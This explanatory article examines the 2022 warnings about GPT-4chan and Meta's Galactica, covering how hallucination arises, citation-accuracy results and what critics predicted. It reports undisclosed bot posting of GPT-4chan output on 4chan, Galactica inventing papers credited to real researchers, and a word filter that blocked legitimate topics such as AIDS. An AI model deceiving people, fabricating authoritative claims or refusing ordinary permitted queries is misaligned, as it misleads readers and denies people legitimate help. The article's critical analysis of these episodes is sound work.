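# The 2022 warnings against Galactica and GPT-4chan, and how they held up

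## Two language models condemned in 2022, and the charge of crying wolf

In 2022, AI researchers publicly condemned two language models, which are programs that write text. A YouTuber trained one of them, GPT-4chan, on posts from a hateful message board. Meta, the parent company of Facebook, made the other, Galactica, to help scientists. Critics warned that the models would hurt people by spreading hatred or false science, and enough time has now passed to check whether they did. The answer matters to the debate over much larger dangers from AI, because people who warn of those dangers often hear that their earlier warnings did not come true.

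Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, presented GPT-4chan in a video on 3 June 2022. He had further trained an existing language model on 134.5 million posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. He then let bots post the model's output on the board without telling anyone there, starting with one bot and later adding nine more. Mellor (2022) reported in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* that the ten bots wrote 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, a tenth of all the posts on the board. Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, for anyone to download. On 21 June two Stanford academics, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, circulated an open letter against the deployment, and hundreds of researchers signed it. They objected to what Kilcher had done with the model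 but did not ask for its removal.

Meta opened a public demo of Galactica on 15 November 2022. Ross Taylor and colleagues, in *Galactica* (2022), presented the model as a tool for "automatically organizing science", and Meta advertised that it could summarize papers, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia-style articles. Visitors soon got it to produce confident nonsense. The trade outlet Voicebot collected examples in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), including claims that land squids exist and that 29 is the highest prime number. Meta took the demo down on 17 November. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which the public adopted even though it also made things up.

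These are the dates that matter for both cases, along with two releases that people often compare them to:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2, an earlier language model, and withholds the full version |
| November 2019 | OpenAI releases the full GPT-2 |
| 3 June 2022 | Kilcher publishes the GPT-4chan video and the model |
| 7 June 2022 | Hugging Face restricts downloads of GPT-4chan, and soon afterwards blocks them |
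| 21 June 2022 | Liang and Reich circulate the open letter |
| 15 November 2022 | Meta opens the Galactica demo |
| 17 November 2022 | Meta takes the demo down |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 24 February 2023 | Meta releases Llama, its next language model, to researchers who apply for it |

### How a language model works

A language model is a program trained on text to predict what comes next. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of GPT-2, gives the recipe in its barest form: "predict the next word, given all of the previous words within some text". In training, the program goes through an enormous quantity of writing (8 million web pages, for GPT-2) and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Whenever it gave the real next word a low probability, the training procedure nudges the program's internal numbers so that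 it will do better next time. For a passage of words w₁ to wₙ, the quantity that training pushes up is

P(w₁) × P(w₂ given w₁) × … × P(wₙ given all the words before it).

The program writes by making the same kind of prediction repeatedly. It takes what the user typed, picks a likely next word, adds it to the text, and predicts again from the longer text.

That formula has no term for truth. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng made this point about Galactica in November 2022, in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*. He said that training of this kind yields text that sounds plausible, and that a model that makes up facts can still score well on it. Researchers use the word hallucination for fluent output that is false or made up, such as a reference to a paper that does not exist.

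A model's weights are its internal numbers. Galactica came in five sizes, from 125 million weights to 120 billion. For practical purposes the weights are the model, because anyone who has the file can run it on a big enough computer without the maker's involvement. A demo is a web page where the public can try a model that runs on its maker's computers. It gives much more limited access, because visitors receive the model's answers but not its weights.

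A base model is a language model trained only on raw text, and it continues whatever text it is given. If a user types the title of an encyclopedia article about a battle that never took place, a base model will tend to write the article, because an article usually follows such a title. Developers can train the model further to follow instructions and decline some requests, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Galactica had no such further training. Ross Taylor, who led the work, admitted a year later that his overstretched team had released a "demo of a base model without checks" (remarks reposted in Willison, 2023).

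Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller body of text to change how it writes. OpenAI gave a harmless example in 2019: GPT-2, fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, could write reviews with a chosen star rating. Kilcher used the same method with worse material, starting from GPT-J, a model whose weights anyone could download. In an essay on the affair, the writing scholar Annette Vee cites a critic, Kathryn Cramer, who told Kilcher that he had avoided OpenAI's more famous GPT-3 because OpenAI "would have banned you for trying" (Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*). OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights on its own computers and could block users it disliked, but nobody could block Kilcher from using a copy of GPT-J on his own disk.

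### Taking down a demo, and taking back a model

Meta could end the Galactica demo immediately because it ran on Meta's machines, but Meta did not try to recall the weights. The statement of 17 November said that the team had "paused the demo for now" and that the models remained available to researchers. According to the change log at Hugging Face (2022), a staff member there disabled the test box on Galactica's page the next day. In 2026 people could still download the largest version from the same page, Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, which showed 701 downloads in the preceding month. The common claim that Meta "withdrew Galactica" is therefore wrong, or at least badly misleading.

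Hugging Face did try to withdraw GPT-4chan's weights. It first gated the model, requiring people to request access or accept terms before downloading it, and then disabled access altogether. By then, users had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere and shared the links, as Andrey Kurenkov recounts in The Gradient (2022). Hugging Face could not remove those copies. Similarly, Meta made researchers fill out a form to get Llama in February 2023, but within about a week someone had posted a link to the leaked weights on 4chan.

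Ending the demo still had some effect. Students and pranksters had needed only a browser to use it, and most of them lost access to Galactica after 17 November. At two bytes per number, the largest version needs some 240 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. The smallest fits on a laptop but is about a thousandth of the size. Anyone with some skill and a budget lost very little.

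Galactica's open demo lasted less than three days, so if the model never produced the fake science that its critics feared, its defenders cannot treat that as a fair trial of the demo. The critics cannot credit the takedown with stopping determined fraudsters either, since those people could have had the weights all along.

### What researchers feared in 2022

The best-known statement of the worry had appeared a year earlier, in 2021, when the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). In Vee's summary, they argued that language models train on masses of barely curated text and then repeat it without understanding it. The danger arises when a person mistakes the output for meaningful speech. Vee adds that they also warned against making such models openly available, and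 she treats GPT-4chan as the kind of model they had expected somebody to build.

The paper was also famous because, by Vee's account, Google fired Gebru in a dispute over it and fired Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, a few months later. Many people who reacted to GPT-4chan and Galactica therefore had in mind a recent example of a large company ignoring a warning and firing those who gave it. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, published in November 2022, mentioned the episode and described the risks of language models as "well understood".

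That was half true. Researchers understood what the models put out. MIT Technology Review's report on the Galactica demo, excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*, pointed to a large body of research on language models' tendency to reproduce prejudice and assert falsehoods as facts. Anyone could confirm this by trying a model for five minutes. It was much less clear how the output affected people after a model was released. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Galactica's critics by saying that the misuse of language models people worried about largely hadn't happened. Ng, who sympathized with both sides, thought the field did not yet have a robust way to weigh such a model's benefits against its harms, and would have liked a more thorough assessment before the demo opened.

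The critics and defenders of 2022 also had little experience to go on. Both were predicting how the public would behave with language models, when hardly anyone outside the field had knowingly talked to one. Users of /pol/ noticed that something strange was flooding their board, and some suspected a government agent or a team of people. Kurenkov observed that even those who worked out that it was a bot never mentioned language models. "Hallucination" in its AI sense was not yet a mainstream word. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president for AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat (2023) that the public had been surprised in November 2022 by failures that would hardly have been news a year later. In between, ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

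### The charge of crying wolf

Critics of GPT-4chan and Galactica warned that these particular systems would hurt people through false, hateful or deceptive output. Risk proponents, who argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, make a different and larger claim. Their opponents often accuse them of crying wolf, saying that their past alarms proved false and so their present ones deserve less belief. The usual example is GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in February 2019 as too dangerous and released in full nine months later, with no disaster before or since.

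People still cite the example of GPT-2. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic, some of whose founders had worked on GPT-2, declared its new model Claude Mythos too powerful for general release. The Economist recalled in *Mythical monster* (2026) that far stronger models had followed GPT-2 "without unleashing Armageddon", though it allowed that the new warning might be right. About two months later Anthropic put Mythos on sale with added guardrails. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the same people had followed a pattern of "Scare, hype, release" for seven years.

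OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2 fits the crying-wolf story less well than one might expect. It warned of misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam, and didn't mention AI escaping human control. It also called withholding the full model an experiment and said OpenAI was "not sure that it is the right decision today". OpenAI then released larger versions at intervals so that outsiders could study each one. The first, as MIT Technology Review noted, was 8% of the size of the full model. When the last came out in November, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also reported that researchers at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school of international studies, had done something very similar to GPT-4chan three years before it appeared, by fine-tuning GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists and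 jihadists, among others.

The GPT-2 warning, the favorite example of a false alarm by risk proponents, was therefore about harm from the same kinds of output that researchers condemned in 2022. This makes it awkward to use against only one group. Anyone who calls it a false alarm should also ask whether the harms predicted from GPT-4chan and Galactica occurred. If it was reasonable to object to those models before there was proof of harm, it should be hard to mock OpenAI for waiting nine months.

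In practice the two groups are often at odds. Bender, of the "stochastic parrots" paper, is now among those who dismiss the AI companies' grander warnings. In May 2026, Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* quoted her calling these warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", which critics say draws attention away from harm the companies are already doing. It is fair to expect people to substantiate their warnings, and this applies equally to the critics of 2022. The questions are whether their claims about GPT-4chan and Galactica held up, and whether anyone has checked those claims as strictly as the claims of risk proponents.

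## Why Galactica wrote convincing false science

Other language models of the time learned from huge, mostly unfiltered collections of web pages and social media. Meta's researchers trained Galactica on a smaller body of good scientific text, which they thought would serve scientists better. In some ways it did, since Galactica beat much larger models on several tests of scientific knowledge. But it still made things up, because good training data does little about the main causes of hallucination.

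### The training text and the special markers

The training text came to 106 billion tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Galactica* counts 48 million papers in the collection, which supply 83% of the text, but about 40 million of them are only abstracts. Galactica learned from the full text of about 8 million. Most of the rest of the collection is computer code, encyclopedias, textbooks, and databases of molecules and proteins. The team filtered out journals with a low impact factor, a rough measure of how often other researchers cite them, and trained each of Galactica's five sizes on the whole collection a little more than four times.

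Papers with Code, the Meta team behind Galactica, also added special markers to the text. Wherever a paper cited another, the team put the cited work's title and first author between an opening and a closing marker. To get a reference, a user can type a sentence, add the opening marker, and let the model continue. In an example from the usage notes published with the team's software, the user types "The Transformer architecture" and an opening marker, and the model correctly writes "Attention is All you Need, Vaswani". In *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, Taylor told the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that Meta had an agreement with Overleaf, a website where scientists write papers, to offer authors citations in this way.

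Another pair of markers enclosed step-by-step work. People who solve a problem on paper usually skip the steps they do in their heads, so a model trained on their solutions learns from incomplete arguments. The team therefore collected about 21,500 worked problems with the steps written out. Some of the solutions use a short computer program for difficult arithmetic. Galactica could write such programs, but the team did not run them in its experiments, so the model predicted their results the same way it predicted any other text.

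Galactica sometimes got this wrong, even in its makers' own showcase. The usage notes include a simple physics question about the mass of an object that accelerates at 3 meters per second squared under a force of 0.6 newtons (the notes leave out "squared"). The answer is 0.2 kilograms. Galactica's output replaces this with a question about the force needed to accelerate a 3-kilogram object. It then correctly cites Newton's second law but inserts a mass of 66 kilograms, which appears in neither question.

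Galactica answered questions and supplied references from its weights, without looking anything up. A model working this way can reproduce some details exactly and others only roughly. Developers can reduce this problem with retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant documents and the model writes with their text in its input. The Galactica paper acknowledged a "strong case" for retrieval but left it to future research, because the team wanted to see "how far we can go with model weights alone". It also warned that a model that stores information in its weights may blend facts together.

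By the standards of 2022, the test results were good. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the largest Galactica model scored 20.4%. PaLM, a Google model with more than four times as many weights, scored 8.8%, although a version that Google had trained further on mathematical text reached 33.6%. The team also asked the models to write 434 well-known equations, given only their names. Galactica got 68.2% right, against 49.0% for the latest GPT-3. Taylor now calls Galactica "a bronze age model", and AI systems have since far exceeded these scores.

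Galactica led its field with a score of 20.4%, but it still got about four out of five problems wrong. It also got nearly a third of the famous equations wrong, including almost two thirds of those from economics. Readers couldn't identify the wrong equations from their typesetting.

### How often Galactica named the right paper

The team tested citations on three sets of examples. For two, they gave the model a concept and checked whether it named the paper that had introduced it. One set had 644 concepts from machine learning, such as ResNet, a design for image recognition, and the other had 110 from elsewhere in science. The third set was closer to real use. The researchers took 1,869 passages from papers kept out of the training data, cut each passage off just before a citation, and checked whether the model named the work cited there.

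For comparison, they ran the same tests on a keyword search and on two versions of a neural search program, which matches texts by meaning. One version had extra training on citations from Galactica's own collection. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| System | Machine-learning concepts | Other scientific concepts | Citations in real passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 125 million weights | 7.0% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
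| Galactica, 1.3 billion | 18.5% | 45.5% | 15.9% |
| Galactica, 6.7 billion | 32.0% | 60.0% | 23.0% |
| Galactica, 30 billion | 44.7% | 66.4% | 31.5% |
| Galactica, 120 billion | 51.9% | 69.1% | 36.6% |
| Keyword search | 30.9% | 17.3% | 5.3% |
| Neural search | 16.4% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Neural search with extra training | 27.6% | 11.8% | 8.2% |

Scores rose with every increase in model size, and the largest model beat every search program on every test set. On real passages it scored 36.6%, more than four times the best search result of 8.2%. The researchers concluded that language models would become a valuable new tool for exploring the literature, which was a reasonable expectation given these results. But the comparison ignores an advantage of search programs: they pick from an index of real papers, so even their wrong answers exist. Galactica wrote its answers one token at a time, so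 it could produce a title that belonged to no real paper.

A wrong answer in this test could still be a real paper, either one unrelated to the passage or a good one that the author happened not to cite. According to Taylor, when the model could not identify what to cite, it sometimes gave a general review article, which a reader might find useful. The 36.6% figure therefore does not mean that Galactica made up the other 63.4%.

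An appendix to the paper separates real but wrong papers from invented ones, though only for a model with 6.7 billion weights. The researchers gave this model the names of 1,705 machine-learning methods and sorted the results by how often the dataset mentions the paper behind each method. These are some of the rows:

| Mentions of the right paper | Right paper | Real but wrong paper | Invented paper |
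|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 31.7% | 54.5% |
| 10 to 24 | 43.0% | 41.2% | 15.8% |
| 100 to 499 | 64.6% | 27.1% | 8.3% |
| 500 or more | 78.6% | 21.4% | 0.0% |

The model never invented a title for the most famous papers, but it did so more than half the time for papers with a single mention. This is a weakness in a research tool, because scientists need little help finding famous papers.

The team could have made invented references much rarer by identifying each paper with a code of letters and numbers instead of its title. In a version trained this way, invented references fell from 54.5% to 3.5% for papers with a single mention, but correct ones also fell, from 13.8% to 1.8%. Nearly all the rest were real papers that didn't fit. The team chose titles because they gave more correct answers, and noted the trade-off. It isn't obvious which failure is worse for readers, who can catch an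 invented title by searching for it but may have to read a real paper to find out that it is the wrong one.

Errors also accumulate over the length of an article. Suppose an article needs five citations, and each independently has a 36.6% chance of being right. The chance that all five are right is 0.366⁵, or about 0.7%. Even at the 69.1% accuracy Galactica reached on general scientific concepts, the chance is only about 16%. Real errors are probably not independent, since an article on a famous topic mostly needs famous papers, so a perfect list is somewhat more likely than this calculation suggests. It would still have been rare, and a reader could not have recognized one just by looking.

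### Temperature

The demo may have done worse than these tests, because of a setting called temperature. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities and then draws a token at random according to them. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + …),

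so that pᵢ is proportional to exp(zᵢ / T). A low temperature exaggerates the differences between the scores, and a high one flattens them. With only three possible tokens, whose scores are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come out like this:

| Temperature | Top choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (always take the top choice) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 18% | 4% |
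| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |

At a temperature of 0.7, the second and third choices together come up about 23% of the time. In ordinary prose this does little harm and often helps, because a sentence can continue in many good ways and a model that always takes the top choice tends to repeat itself. The usage notes from Papers with Code show this repetition in an encyclopedia-style article, where three sentences in a row begin "The multi-head attention mechanism is". The notes recommend a different sampling method for less repetitive documents.

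A citation is different, because only one title is right. If the top choice at each of ten tokens were as likely as in the example above, the model would pick it all ten times in only about 7% of cases. In practice, after the first few words of a famous title, a model gives the correct next token a probability close to 100%, so the errors occur mainly with obscure papers. The model also doesn't go back to correct a wrong token. It predicts the next one from the text so far, including the error, so it tends to produce a plausible title that no paper has.

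Taylor told Lambert that the team raised the temperature to 0.7 for the demo, which improved the prose but made the citations worse. The model began to "hallucitate", as he put it. In his view, the citations had worked very well before the change, and people wrongly concluded from the demo that the idea of generating them was a failure.

He is probably right that the temperature setting did harm, but it can only be part of the explanation. Lowering the temperature makes a model choose its most likely output more often, which doesn't help if that output is wrong. The invented titles in the appendix came from the team's own tests, not the demo.

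Taylor also mentions that Galactica got about 48% of the problems in GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, right at the first attempt. When it had 100 attempts at each problem, at least one was right for 98% of them. The model could therefore produce a correct solution to nearly every problem if given enough attempts, but a visitor to the demo saw one attempt at a time, with no sign of whether it was correct.

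### Why good data did not prevent hallucination

The team had hoped that careful selection of the training text would keep falsehoods out of the model. Models do repeat some of the errors they are trained on, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, showed mathematically that a base model will produce errors even if its training text contains none. In one example, the researchers asked a leading open model three times for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

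Their argument compares writing with a simpler task, telling valid statements from false ones. Take a mixture that is half true statements and half plausible errors, and use the language model to sort them, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that sorts badly must also write badly, and they prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − (number of valid answers / number of wrong answers) − δ.

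For a birthday the middle term is tiny, because 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from how often things occur in the training text. Ordinary training keeps δ small, because correcting any mismatch would improve the model's score. The error rate in writing therefore depends mostly on how well the model can sort correct text from errors. It can learn to recognize correct spelling, which follows patterns. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so if the date wasn't in the training text, the model can do no better than chance.

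They also estimate how often this will happen, using an idea of Alan Turing's. If many of the facts in a collection appear only once, there must be many more of the same kind that it missed, and the share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of how often a new one will turn up. A model whose probabilities match the world has to assign some probability to these missing facts, and it guesses what they are. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

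Galactica's citations fit this account well. Invented citations were most common for papers with a single mention and disappeared for those with 500 or more. This is not a strict test of the theorem, which concerns the overall error rate on facts without any pattern, because titles have some pattern. But it suggests that removing bad journals could never have solved the problem, since most of the scientific literature is respectable and rarely cited. Galactica's makers had already concluded from its score of only 26% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common false beliefs, that bad data could not be the whole problem.

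The same reasoning helps to explain why the false science was so convincing. Galactica had millions of scientific articles to learn the style from, but a particular result might appear in only one of them. So the model could learn the style almost perfectly but the facts only in part. The usage notes contain an unintended example of this. The prompt is the title of a nonexistent survey of machine learning and an author called John Smith, and the model supplies an abstract that promises "a comprehensive overview of the field". People who can write in this style usually know something about the subject, and readers rely on that more than they realize.

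Kalai and colleagues do not think hallucination is inevitable. A program could answer only from a fixed list and a calculator, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never make anything up. Further training can make a language model more likely to admit that it doesn't know, but Galactica had no such training, and reference lists and encyclopedia articles contain few examples of an author admitting ignorance.

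Later models do get further training, and Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining hallucinations to how developers grade them. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it is unsure. Galactica's citation test worked the same way, because it counted only correct answers.

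"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how confident it must be to answer and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a required confidence of 90%, a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 9, and "I don't know" would score 0. A model that is right with probability p would then average p − 9(1 − p) points for answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than 0.9.

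Further training can also make the problem worse. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones, so a plausible fabrication can score higher than an admission of ignorance.

Retrieval, which Galactica lacked, reduces hallucination but does not end it. Kalai and colleagues note that a model still has an incentive to guess whenever the search finds nothing useful. Even when the search finds the right document, the model may not use it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes accept a statement because it appeared in their training text, rather than judging it by the passage they were given.

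### What Meta promised and what its researchers wrote

Meta's researchers knew about the problem in November 2022, before the theory explaining it appeared. They wrote in the model's description on Hugging Face that it was "often prone to hallucination", especially on less cited topics, and that training on high-quality academic text did not prevent this. They did not guarantee that its output would be true and advised against using Galactica in a product without safeguards.

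The paper was less direct about hallucination, which is missing from its list of limitations. That list covers the lack of access to paywalled research, a bias toward popular papers and weak general knowledge. The paper comes closest to the subject in the list of future work that follows, where the entry on verification reads, "we need assurances that their generations are correct and factual". It describes a software layer to provide such assurances as critical for any production use of language models.

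Meta advertised the demo in a different tone. The launch announcement, which Dataconomy (2022) reproduced, listed the tasks Galactica could do but did not indicate how often it would get them wrong. Social Media Today described a button that added more text with each press until it had produced an entire research paper with references and formulas. *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, quotes Yann LeCun as writing on launch day that Galactica "will generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". Galactica did generate formulas, but in the team's own test it gave the expected reference only slightly more than a third of the time.

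LeCun also compared the tool to driving assistance, which helps a driver without replacing one. That is a sensible way to use a language model, but visitors to the demo could not see which sentences were false the way a driver can see the road. The demo lacked the kind of verification layer that the paper called for. It did carry a notice, which The News International's *Critics reject Meta-trained AI made to make scientific research easier* quoted: "NEVER FOLLOW ADVICE FROM A LANGUAGE MODEL WITHOUT VERIFICATION." Visitors who took this seriously had to check that every reference existed and then read the cited paper to see whether it supported the claim.

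## What Galactica's critics said and what Meta took down

Visitors began checking Galactica's output within hours of its launch on 15 November 2022 and posted what they found on Twitter. In *A Few Words About Bullshit*, Marcus wrote that Galactica "prevaricates" a lot. He credited David Chapman, who has a doctorate in AI, with catching perhaps the first example, an account of bears in space that Galactica had invented. Minutes after Marcus saw it, a friend started sending him more examples of false science and mathematics in perfect academic style.

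Over the next few days, critics reported what the demo had written, predicted what would happen if people used it, and occasionally said what Meta or others should do. They often did all of this in the same post, which has confused later arguments about whether they were right. A screenshot is enough to support a report, but a prediction can take years to check, and a demand may be reasonable even if the feared harm never happens.

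### What the demo wrote

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, ran the most informative tests, because he asked ordinary questions about his own field. AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science* describes two of them. When Black asked about building realistic 3D models of clothed people from a single image or video, Galactica cited a nonexistent paper and code repository by Albert Pumarola, a real researcher at Meta. In another test, it wrote an abstract for a nonexistent paper by Thiemo Alldieck, a real researcher at Google. Black concluded that in all his tests Galactica "was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative".

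Wikipedia editors JPxG, Cuerden and colleagues (2022) had a similar experience when they asked the demo for an encyclopedia entry on The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper. In their Signpost article, *Galactic dreams, encyclopedic reality*, they wrote that they could not tell the prose from a person's, but that the entry contained the false claim that the newspaper had started out in print.

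Other visitors tried to get the most harmful output they could from the demo. Tristan Greene (2022), a technology journalist, got it to write encyclopedia entries on the benefits of suicide and of being white, research papers in favor of eating crushed glass, and incorrect instructions for making napalm. JPxG and colleagues recount that one of the crushed-glass papers recommended glass as a source of silicon for the bones. Another reviewed studies in which pigs supposedly gained weight and died less often when fed crushed glass. Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense Before Being Pulled* quotes an answer about linguistic prejudice that claimed Black people "don't have a language of their own".

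These two kinds of test support different conclusions. As a base model, Galactica wrote an article to fit whatever title it was given, so the crushed-glass papers are evidence that it could help someone who wanted to deceive others. Black got false answers when he wanted true ones, which is evidence that it could mislead the scientists it was meant to help.

Neither sort shows how often the demo failed, since people post the failures that amuse or alarm them. Some visitors found the demo promising and useful, according to Creative Collaboration's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022). One reader of the statistics blog that had criticized Yann LeCun posted the demo's unedited article on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and the article is a serviceable introduction. So Greene went too far in writing that everything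 Galactica put out was "demonstrably wrong". The milder claim, that it was often wrong and that a reader couldn't tell when, was true, and the team's own citation tests are consistent with it.

### What the critics predicted

Black made the most detailed forecast. He expected Galactica's text to get into real journal submissions, where it would be hard to detect and would influence how people think. Researchers would receive citations for papers they had never written, other authors would copy those citations into their own reference lists, and the false papers would gradually acquire a real citation record. He called this an era of "deep scientific fakes" and thought a warning label would not prevent it. "Pandora's box is open," he wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022).

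Marcus's warnings were more dramatic. In his first post, he predicted that high school students would use Galactica to fool their teachers and said the rest of us "should be terrified". By 17 November, The Decoder had quoted him calling the model an "epochal event" and a possible tipping point in a "gigantic increase in the flow of misinformation". He also reported that Galactica's encyclopedia article about him was 85% wrong.

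Simon Greenhill, a professor at the University of Auckland, thought Galactica would mainly benefit plagiarists, cheating students and paper mills, which sell fake research papers. According to an article in The Conversation, Galactica "could make it easier" to mass-produce fraudulent papers and might further erode public trust in research. Greene worried that people might share generated studies on social media as proof that glass was healthy or that Jews were evil. He thought thousands of Facebook users might believe them.

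These forecasts vary a lot in how easily they could be proved wrong. Black made a definite prediction that false text "will slip into real scientific submissions". The Conversation wrote only about what "could" happen, which is compatible with almost any outcome. None of the forecasts gave a date or an amount, and it isn't always clear whether they were about Galactica or language models in general.

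Two of the best-known critics made almost no forecasts about Galactica. Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, argued that a language model has no access to truth, only to information about which word forms tend to occur together. She called the demo's errors "entirely predictable". In a March 2022 paper, she and her colleague Chirag Shah had already opposed using language models as search engines, arguing that a search system has to help people make sense of what they find.

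Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington who studies how information spreads, objected chiefly to Galactica's advertising. In a remark collected by the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, he complained that the model "pretends to be a portal to knowledge" when it was "just a random bullshit generator". Mark Riedl, an AI professor at Georgia Tech, suggested waiting until people could trust a model before naming it after the Encyclopedia Galactica, Isaac Asimov's fictional store of all knowledge.

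Bergstrom's word "random" was unfair, because nobody could get Galactica's scores on multiple-choice questions by luck. A commenter on the statistics blog asked whether a bullshit generator would do well on such questions. But Bergstrom's complaint about the advertising doesn't depend on that word, or on any future harm. Meta could have addressed it by describing the demo differently.

### Who asked Meta to take it down

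None of the best-known critics appears to have asked Meta to close the demo while it was running. The nearest thing is Marcus's warning of a tipping point if Galactica was "not stopped", and those words are The Decoder's paraphrase. His own post asked for nothing. This table sorts the main statements:

| Critic | Report | Forecast | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | False answers in his own field, and invented papers by real people | Fakes will enter journals and collect citations | Scientists should "stick with Wikipedia" |
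| Marcus | Convincing false science and mathematics | A huge increase in misinformation, unless someone stops the model | None stated |
| Bender | Fluent and wrong text, as expected | None specific to Galactica | None stated |
| Bergstrom | A bullshit generator sold as a source of knowledge | None stated | None stated |
| Greenhill | None stated | Paper mills, plagiarists and cheating students will benefit | None stated |
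| Greene | Racist, antisemitic and dangerous articles | People could believe them and hurt themselves or others | Companies that ignore misuse shouldn't deploy such models, and regulators should raise the bar |

Greene made his demand after the demo had closed, and it concerned future models. He hoped the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, would cover systems like Galactica.

Several people thought Meta should have prepared better. Andrew Ng would have preferred limited trials first, to learn whether outsiders found the model useful and how to reduce the harm. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, told The Daily Beast that such a system probably had desirable uses despite its "many predictable flaws". Gizmodo reports that he would have liked serious user studies before the release and more candor about undesirable uses. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher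 then at Berkeley, told a reporter that a more capable successor might help people make chemical weapons or bombs. He called on Meta to add filters and to check for such dangers before releasing a model.

In effect, most of the criticism was that Meta released the demo too early and oversold it. That is a much more modest complaint than people remember. In the popular version, a mob of frightened academics got a model banned.

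### The complaint about the filter

Galactica already had a filter, which also drew complaints. Willie Agnew, a computer science researcher, found that the demo returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", as Vice reported. According to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days*, it also would not generate text about naked mole rats, yet gave step-by-step instructions for making a bomb from fertilizer. Greene was struck that a scientific assistant would not respond to the word "AIDS" but would produce the claim that white people were "the only race that has a history of civilization".

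This is what one would expect from a filter that looks for particular words. It blocks studies of slurs along with the slurs themselves, and it misses a racist article that uses only polite vocabulary. In a tool for scientists, it hinders people with a legitimate interest in the blocked subjects, including everyone who works on HIV. Ross Taylor later told Lambert that the team had added the filter to keep out obviously offensive material and that it "created backlash as well".

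*Incident 399* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harm from AI systems, records both the bad science and the blocked queries. It names Meta, Facebook and minority groups as the parties allegedly harmed, but no one who had believed a false paper. That is unsurprising for a demo that lasted two days, but it means the entry documents bad output and not the consequences that Black and Marcus had forecast.

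The two complaints also conflict, because a longer list of banned words would have stopped some of Greene's articles but blocked more of Agnew's searches. Better filters than word lists are possible, but building them takes time and people, and Taylor's team was short of both.

### LeCun's defense

LeCun answered the critics on Twitter for days, and at more length in the comments under *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work*, a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman. There he described Galactica as a "super predictive keyboard" that suggests the next piece of text, reference or formula to a scientist writing a paper. The team had used it this way on the Galactica paper. Towards AI, an online publication, quotes the paper's acknowledgment that the model had recommended missing citations and helped to write the abstract and conclusion.

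This is a sensible description of a useful tool, but as Gelman pointed out, it is not much like LeCun's launch-day promise of a whole generated paper. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made a similar objection when LeCun told him that Galactica wasn't meant for the quick trials people were posting. Davis replied that if its makers didn't want visitors to submit titles for encyclopedia articles, the home page "should not invite them" to do so.

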